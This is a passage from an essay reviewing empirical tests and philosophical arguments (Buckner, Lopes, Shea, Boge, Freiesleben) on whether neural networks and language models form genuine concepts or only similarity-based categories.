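The models tested are old. The largest, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, also did worse than chance on a small sample with the distractor in between. Misra and colleagues concluded that making models larger might not be enough, but noted that larger models did better on other kinds of reasoning when they wrote out intermediate steps, which the test didn't allow. A model that first writes "the dax is the penguin" has a much easier problem. We therefore can't infer from these scores how the models of 2026 would do. Misra and colleagues also didn't test people with the same distractors.

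*XCOMPS* (2025) extends COMPS to several languages, using the same 521 concepts and again pairing each one with others that resemble it. In the original test, models easily recognised that a bear breathes and a bottle doesn't, but had more trouble recognising that a walrus is a mammal and a shark isn't. A test that used only pairs as different as a bear and a bottle would have overestimated how reliably the models applied the category.

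Categories should also support inferences from the specific to the general. If a picture shows a cat, it also shows an animal. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) tests this by replacing a specific category in a question with a broader one that includes it. A model gets credit only if it also correctly answers four similar questions that use categories the original doesn't belong to. If all five had yes-or-no answers, a model that guessed at random would get credit about 3% of the time, and one that always said yes would never get credit.

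That study concludes that training on pictures as well as text helps models use their knowledge of categories but doesn't change that knowledge much. If so, a model can have a category and still fail the inference test because it doesn't apply the category to the question.

A category should also let someone infer the properties of one member from those of another. If one robin turns out to have hollow bones, other robins probably do too. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tests this with invented words, so that a model can't already know the answers. Sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" each link one made-up thing to one property, and no sentence mentions a category. The categories exist only because some things share more properties than others do.

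The test then gives one of these things a new property and checks whether the model extends it to that thing's closest relative. It also measures how readily the model extends properties from things outside the category, because a model that extended every property to everything would otherwise look very good at inference. Saxe and colleagues' network was somewhat like this early in training, when it extended a fact about the canary to the oak as well as to the salmon.

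### Right answers from the wrong rule

A system could pass the other three tests without using the rule the experimenters had in mind. If all the dogs in the training and test pictures were on grass, a readout for grass would work on new breeds, would not prevent the system from telling Rex from Fido, and would attach any fact about dogs to the right pictures.

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, tried to separate a rule from the patterns that usually come with it. They used a game on a grid of 49 covered tiles, in which the player tries to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a pyramid, or a shape and its copy.

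For each rule, Kumar and colleagues also made boards that were statistically similar to the rule's boards but didn't come from the rule. They trained a small network to predict the colour of one tile from all the others. Then they started with a random board, hid one tile at a time and recoloured it according to the network's prediction, going over the whole board twenty times. They called the results metamers, after colours that look the same but are different mixtures of light. The metamers generally matched the rule's boards in how many tiles were red, how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, and how often three tiles in a chain did.

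Eight hundred people played the game, each with boards from one rule or from that rule's metamers. On average across the eight rules, people did better on the rules' boards than on the metamers. Kumar and colleagues also trained four types of network to play, and all four did better on the metamers. In a follow-up experiment, when the red tiles formed a shape and its copy, half of the people chose a tile that had to be red because of the copy. The main network didn't choose a tile near the copy.

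There were exceptions. People didn't benefit from symmetry, since they did about equally well on symmetrical boards and their metamers. The main network could benefit from some rules, because it did better on real rectangles and crosses than on their metamers.

The comparison may also favour the networks on the metamers. A small network generated those boards, so they contain the regularities that such a network can learn and may leave out those it can't. Each network practised on at least two million boards of one type, while people played about two dozen boards after a lifetime of seeing rectangles and pyramids. The experiment shows that the same game can reward different strategies, but it doesn't show that people would have found the rules without that earlier experience.

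Another approach is to ask the model to state the rule. ConceptARC is a collection of puzzles about simple ideas, such as being inside or outside something. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues had models write down the rule as well as produce the answer, then judged whether the rule expressed the intended idea.

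When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy. But even the best models' rules often relied on superficial patterns that happened to fit the examples, and they captured the intended idea far less often than people's rules did. When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but a good share of their rules were still the intended ones. In those cases a model described the change correctly but couldn't carry it out. Accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' ability to abstract from text and underestimate their ability to abstract from pictures.

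A written rule is only indirect evidence of how a model solved a puzzle, because the model might solve it one way and write down a rule that describes another. People might do this too, and Russell distrusted other psychologists' reports of introspection for much the same reason. If the rule gives the wrong answer for a grid that the model got right, the model didn't solve the puzzle that way, but even if the rule gives the right answer, the model may have solved the puzzle another way.

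A score can also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark, is a set of small interactive environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover by experiment. For example, a model might solve 60% of them with one connecting program and nearly all of them with another that gives it better access to its earlier moves.

The model would be the same both times, so the difference couldn't come from what it had learned in training. Perhaps it could work out the rules in both cases but sometimes lost track of them with the first program, or perhaps seeing its earlier moves helped it find the rules. The two scores wouldn't be enough to tell which explanation is right.

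A nearly perfect score in unfamiliar environments would make it hard to believe that the model had only memorised answers, but it wouldn't show which rules the model used. In any one environment, the rule its designers intended and some narrower rule might call for the same moves. To find out which one the model had learned, the designers would need to change the environment so that the two rules called for different moves, and then see what the model did.

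## The dispute over whether similarity can yield a concept

Tests can show what a network's categories are useful for, but some philosophers think nothing built from resemblances could be a concept, however well it performed on them. Others think networks have at last shown how a mind that encounters only particular things could form general ideas. The two sides largely agree about how the networks work.

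### How a network leaves things out

Locke said we form general ideas by leaving out whatever distinguishes the particulars, but he never explained how a mind does this. In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner (2018) argues that convolutional networks, which engineers developed to recognise objects in photographs, show one way it could happen.

Photographs of the same animal in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel. Differences in size, position and angle make almost anything harder to recognise, so engineers call them nuisance variables. Buckner proposes that each layer of the network converts its input into a form in which these differences matter less, until different views of cats lie closer to one another than to views of dogs. He calls this process transformational abstraction, and it depends on convolution and pooling.

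In convolution, the network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel in a row from the one to its right, so it responds wherever a dark pixel (0) is followed by a bright one (1). An edge from bright to dark gives −1, which the network changes to zero. Pooling then replaces each group of neighbouring results with the largest one.

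| Position of the edge | Pixels | After the filter | Largest in each group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| One pixel to the left | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| One pixel to the right | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 |

The edge is in different places in the first two rows, but the pooled results are the same. They show that there is an edge on the left, but not its exact position. In the third row, the edge has crossed into the next group, so the result changes. Larger shifts stop mattering only after several rounds, because each round covers a wider stretch of the picture than the one before. Later filters also combine edges into corners, and corners into shapes.

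Averaging the results would also hide the edge's position, but unlike taking the largest, it would reduce the edge to a third of its strength, much as Galton's plate reduced one man's crooked nose to an eighth.

Buckner thinks pooling leaves out the details that differ between examples, a step Locke couldn't explain, but it leaves out only some of them. The designers decided in advance that exact position shouldn't matter, while the network has to learn from labelled pictures that a chair can be any colour. Buckner still counts the network as learning from experience, because the built-in assumption about position applies to objects in general, not just chairs.

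He defines one form of representation as more abstract than another, for a given range of sorting tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require a system to ignore. Locke's general triangle can then be a region of the embedding space where triangles of all shapes lie close together and squares lie elsewhere, so it needn't be a picture with contradictory angles.

### From the category back to an example

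Hume thought that we reason about triangles by calling up suitable examples, but he attributed the choice to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Buckner suggests that a mind could find suitable examples by running its transformations in reverse. A classifier keeps some of the details it learns to discount, and Buckner cites evidence that some of these, such as an object's pose, are easier to read from a network's deep layers than from the original pixels, though neural collapse may still remove them from the last layer. He also describes a network that drew chairs from many angles, including some chairs halfway between two designs.

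Reconstructing an image from a pooled result is harder than pooling it. The result 1 0 could have come from an edge in any of three places, so the network can't recover the edge's location from that result alone. Buckner acknowledges this, and says that programs deal with it by using extra assumptions about what pictures usually look like or separately trained layers. But a program that draws a hundred different chairs has only supplied examples, while Hume's reasoner also has to check a general claim against them.

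In a later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner extends his approach to memory, imagination and other faculties. Words and Objects' *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* argues that image generators might explain how we picture a bell when asked to, but not how the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food in someone who has often encountered the two together. This seems right about image generators, but language models do learn which words tend to follow others.

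Buckner claims only that networks form category representations. He doesn't try to show that they have concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, ones that different thinkers can share and that set a standard of correctness. Someone who put whales under the shared concept of a fish would be making a mistake, whereas a network that groups whales with sharks has a category that includes whales.

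### The red triangle

In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) accepts this description of convolutional networks and concludes that they can't have concepts. He argues that if they abstract as Locke described, they face the objection Husserl raised against such theories in his *Logical Investigations*.

On the empiricist theory, someone who sees a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle gets the idea of red by noticing that the first two are alike, and the idea of a triangle by noticing that the first and third are alike. But the red triangle belongs to both pairs, and "alike" describes both equally well. To tell the pairs apart, we have to add that one pair is alike in colour and the other in shape.

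The similarity theory still has to explain what makes two red things alike in colour. If they share one and the same respect, the theory has relied on an identity it was supposed to explain. If they are alike in colour because each resembles various other red things, we have to say which resemblance counts, since those things also resemble one another in several ways, perhaps in size or in being made of paper. Adding more resemblances only postpones the problem.

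Lopes finds the same pattern in neural networks. Pooling collects similar responses into a summary, the next layer collects similar summaries, and so on. He also cites the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom. Its designers represented each picture as an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and took a small distance between two embeddings to mean that the network treated the pictures as similar.

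Lopes argues that reasoning requires identity, which similarities of similarities can never produce, however many layers there are. For example, "all triangles have three sides" and "this is a triangle" imply "this has three sides" only if "triangle" means exactly the same thing in both premises, not just something similar.

### Half-entities

According to Lopes, such a network recognises only a "half-entity". The term comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that young children first use all words much as adults use "water". A child who knows "water" can report that there is some here and some more over there. To use "apple" as adults do, the child must also know what counts as one apple and what counts as another, and whether this is the same apple as before. That requires words or symbols for identity, number, "every" and "some".

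Anna might take all the herons at the pond for one bird, but she at least has the idea of one bird. On Lopes's view, a network lacks even that idea and registers only that there is heron about. He quotes an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which a network learns to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter. They say the network has a group of similar pictures but no idea that they all show one man. If Lopes is right, such a network couldn't pass Russell's belief test either, because knowing that an image represents no one individual requires the idea of an individual.

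Some networks make roughly the mistakes we would expect from half-entities. Words and Objects reports tests of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. CLIP was right more than 92% of the time with single objects, such as a red cube. With two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, its accuracy on new combinations fell to about 31%, and for relations such as "cube behind cylinder" it was zero. Red, blue, cube and sphere may all have been in the embedding, but nothing reliably settled which colour went with which shape. Galton's composites similarly lost which nose went with which chin. CLIP dates from 2021, however, so we can't infer from these scores how later image models would do.

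Lopes keeps a role for networks by proposing that the mind has two systems. The first learns resemblances much as a network does, and may explain why some birds seem more typical than others. After enough exposure to nearly triangular things, it triggers the symbol TRIANGLE in the second system, which is a language of thought. The symbols in this language combine like words and include ones for identity, "not" and "every".

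### Sorting by colour without an idea of colour

Husserl was right that overall resemblance can't single out one respect in which things are alike, such as colour. Suppose a network gives the red triangle the embedding (1, 1), the red square (1, −1) and the green triangle (−1, 1), where the first number reflects colour and the second shape. The red triangle is 2 away from both of the others, so distance alone gives no reason to group it with the red square by colour rather than with the green triangle by shape.

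A later layer can still sort them by colour. If it multiplies the two numbers by the weights 1 and 0 and adds the results, the red things score 1 and the green one −1. The weights fix the respect in which the things are compared, and the network can apply them without also having a representation of colour, just as a coin-sorting machine can sort by diameter without a concept of diameter. The regress starts only if a system has to recognise the respect before it can respond to it.

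Sorting also makes things the same in a way that resemblance alone does not. In a long row of colour samples running from red to yellow, each sample may look just like its neighbours although the two ends look quite different. But if the first sample has the same label as the second, and the second has the same label as the third, then the first and third must share a label too. By setting a threshold, a network turns degrees of likeness into groups with definite members.

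Lopes could reply that a definite group may be the wrong one. If the red things in training were also the bright ones, the number that we call colour might reflect brightness. But symbols face the same problem, which Russell illustrated with a horse whose bolting didn't reveal whether it had reacted to a bear or to the smell of one. On Lopes's account, TRIANGLE means triangles because experience of triangular things causes the mind to lock on to that property. If a causal link is enough to give a symbol its meaning, it is hard to see why a similar link couldn't do the same for a network's output.

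The symbol would still be much more useful than the output, because the mind could combine it with "every" and "the same". But the regress doesn't show that a network could never develop such symbols itself.

Russell had used a similar argument in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He argued that if we try to do without the universal whiteness by saying that white things resemble one another, we have to admit resemblance itself as a universal. His argument is about what the world contains, so even if it succeeds, an animal or a machine might respond to whiteness without representing it as one thing that many objects share.

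The regress would also apply to much of human perception. Buckner argues that the visual cortex works in broadly the same way as a convolutional network, alternating steps that detect features with steps that tolerate variation. He admits the match is loose, partly because small changes to a picture can fool a network without fooling a person. Lopes can accept the comparison, because he thinks people have a second system. But neurons must somehow implement that system too, and if they can, an argument about resemblance isn't enough to show that artificial networks can't.

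It is less clear whether the objection applies to transformers, the networks behind current language models. They don't need pooling layers and instead use attention, which updates each token's embedding with information from other tokens according to how well they match. Matching is a measure of similarity, and Lopes says his conclusion holds for any theory that derives concepts from resemblance. But a token such as "triangle" enters the network as exactly the same item each time, and attention can carry information about it from one position to another. Experiments are needed to determine whether a transformer learns to compute with identity.

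### Sameness in things never seen

In one of the simplest experiments, proposed by Marcus in 1998, a network receives a five-digit binary number, such as 01010, and has to give the same number back. The network trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, and is tested on odd numbers, which end in 1. People usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested two small networks on the task. In the first, every input had its own connection to every output. Training changes a connection in proportion to the input it carries, and the last input was always 0 during training, so its connections never changed. This network learned all the even numbers but copied only 12% of the odd ones. The second network was convolutional, so it used the same weights at every position, and what it learned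 about a 1 in other positions also applied to the last position. It copied every odd number correctly.

In the second network, moving a digit in the input moves it in the same way in the output. If *f* is what the network computes and *T* shifts the digits along, then

*f*(*Tx*) = *T f*(*x*)

The network can therefore handle a 1 in the last position correctly even if it resembles nothing the network received there during training. However, Mitchell and Bowers built this symmetry in, so the network didn't learn that the positions were interchangeable.

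Copying is also simpler than judging that two things are the same, but even an ordinary network can compare inputs it has not received before. For two numbers, *x* and *y*, one unit can compute *x* − *y* and another *y* − *x*, where each outputs zero if its result is negative. Their outputs add up to |*x* − *y*|, which is zero only if the numbers are equal. The network can compare two whole embeddings by adding up these sums for every pair of corresponding entries. This comparison doesn't use earlier inputs, whereas in Lopes's version of the regress, the respect in which things are alike depends on resemblances to earlier inputs.

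Atticus Geiger and colleagues studied a harder task, called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of items and has to output yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The correct output is yes for (A, A) with (B, B) and for (A, B) with (C, D), but no for (A, A) with (B, C). If we write 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the correct output depends on the product of the two, like the categories of shoes that averaging couldn't separate. The items were random lists of numbers, and the network could also handle new ones.

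*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tested whether the network first worked out if each pair matched. The researchers ran the network on one problem and replaced part of its internal activity with the same part from another problem. If that part represented whether the first pair matched, the answer should change whenever the problems differed in this respect. They found parts that behaved almost exactly as predicted. Each was a pattern across many units, which a search for separate units would have missed.

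This is good evidence that "these two match" can be a step in a network's computation. However, it comes from a small network on an artificial task, and the researchers used a trained search to find the patterns, so the result partly depends on how flexible the search was. The network also judged only whether two descriptions were the same. It would classify two indistinguishable robins as a match, but counting robins requires representing that there are two of them.

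### Roles and fillers in a language model

Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for a more flexible mechanism in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a language model two examples of a pattern such as ABA or ABB, made from unrelated tokens, and the beginning of a third. After "cup tree cup" and "lamp fish lamp", for example, the model had to continue "sock moon" with "sock".

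Working mainly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Heads in the early layers represent each token by its role in the pattern, so that "cup", "lamp" and "sock" all count as the A item. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Later heads find the token that fills this role and make it the answer.

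To test this account, Yukang Yang and colleagues copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into another. If the middle heads represent roles, copying their activity from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt should make the model continue with the ABA prompt's own B item, not a word from the ABB prompt. The results supported the account.

The middle heads therefore do the same thing whatever the words are, and they developed during training, without a built-in system of symbols. But the patterns are simple, and "the A item" may mean little more than a position in the sequence. The experiment doesn't show that a model uses such heads when it reasons about dogs, or that it has anything like the quantifier "every". Concepts may need more than resemblance, as Lopes says, and networks may be able to learn some of what else concepts need.

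In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2023) distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation, which fits these results better than the distinction between similarity and identity. A computation is content-specific if it gives good results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. For example, learning to label certain pictures "train" teaches a network nothing about how to label cherries. By contrast, inferring that Abe flies from the premises that all sparrows fly and that Abe is a sparrow is not content-specific, because the same step works for any other animals and abilities.

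Comparing similarities can itself be a general computation. Shea describes programs that store their past experiences and compare each new situation with all of them, using the same procedure whatever the experiences were. Such a program can learn from a single experience, but the comparison takes longer as the store grows. A network's special-purpose connections work quickly once learned, but learning new ones can disrupt the old.

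Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and connect them. Suppose a birdwatcher hears that every heron in the county now has a ring on its leg. When a grey shape lands by the pond, she identifies it as a heron through special-purpose perception. She then uses general inference to conclude that it must have a ring, so she knows what to look for. The language models that assigned a robin's properties to the wrong made-up animal had plenty of special-purpose knowledge about robins, but they couldn't reliably carry out the general inference.

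### Stand-ins for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) takes a position between Buckner's and Lopes's. He thinks networks have stand-ins for concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. Part of a network is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as the concept in all of those tasks but not in at least one task outside the set.

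Boge deliberately sets a low standard for real concepts, one that some animals could meet. To have a concept of red, for example, an animal must also be able to represent some contrasting colour and at least two properties of another sort, such as shapes, that it can combine with the colours. A parrot named Alex seems to have met this standard. He could answer questions about whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even when he had never seen them before.

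As evidence for proxies, Boge describes experiments by David Bau and colleagues on an image generator. They found units whose activity matched the places where trees appeared in the pictures. The more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees the generator drew. The units therefore helped to produce the trees and weren't merely active at the same time.

The same generator had units that produced meaningless smudges. Boge argues that a system that puts greyish-violet smudges in bedrooms along with beds has learned only which pixels go together, and has no concept of a bed. This argument isn't very convincing, because the smudges might be a failure of drawing. Someone with a leaky pen can leave smudges on a picture of a bedroom without thinking that bedrooms contain them.

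A better reason for caution is Boge's doubt that a network trained for one fixed objective can keep connecting a concept to new ones, as a student does with "gene" over several years. He allows that future systems might deserve more credit. His definition also makes it hard to tell a proxy from a concept by testing. A proxy must fail at some task where a concept would succeed, but researchers can try only so many tasks, so a part of a network that has passed them all might still be a proxy.

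Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires two kinds of evidence to say that part of a network represents a concept. The part has to become active when the network is given instances of the concept, and removing or altering it has to change what the network can do with the concept. By these criteria, he finds little support for the popular idea that single units represent human concepts.

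Much of the evidence for that idea comes from another study by Bau and colleagues, who compared the region of a picture where a unit was most active with the region that people had labelled. They divided the area of overlap by the total area that the two regions covered. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 10, the score is 10/190, or about 5%. That would have been enough to count the unit as a detector for the labelled concept, since the threshold was 4%. Even the best examples they showed scored only about 30%. In one network, 37 units counted as airplane units.

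Freiesleben adds that removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant category by only about 8% on average, and he infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because if many units have the same function, removing one may barely affect accuracy even if the network would fail without the whole group. His criticism also leaves open whether patterns across many units represent concepts, as the pattern for matching pairs seemed to in the equality task.

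Freiesleben finds mixed evidence on the broader question of whether networks learn human concepts. Features that a network learns for one task often help with another, so they can't all be accidents of the training pictures. Researchers have also found directions in networks that correspond to human concepts, such as a direction for red that affects whether a network recognises a fire engine. But such directions can depend on a shortcut, as the direction for dogs did when all the dogs were on grass.

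Networks also rely on features that people don't use. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon, although people see no difference. Freiesleben cites work suggesting that such mistakes often come from texture patterns that predict the right label in ordinary photographs. A network might sort sweaters from shoes by a texture that nobody has noticed. Its category would apply correctly to new sweaters, as Buckner's account requires, even though no person had a concept of that texture.
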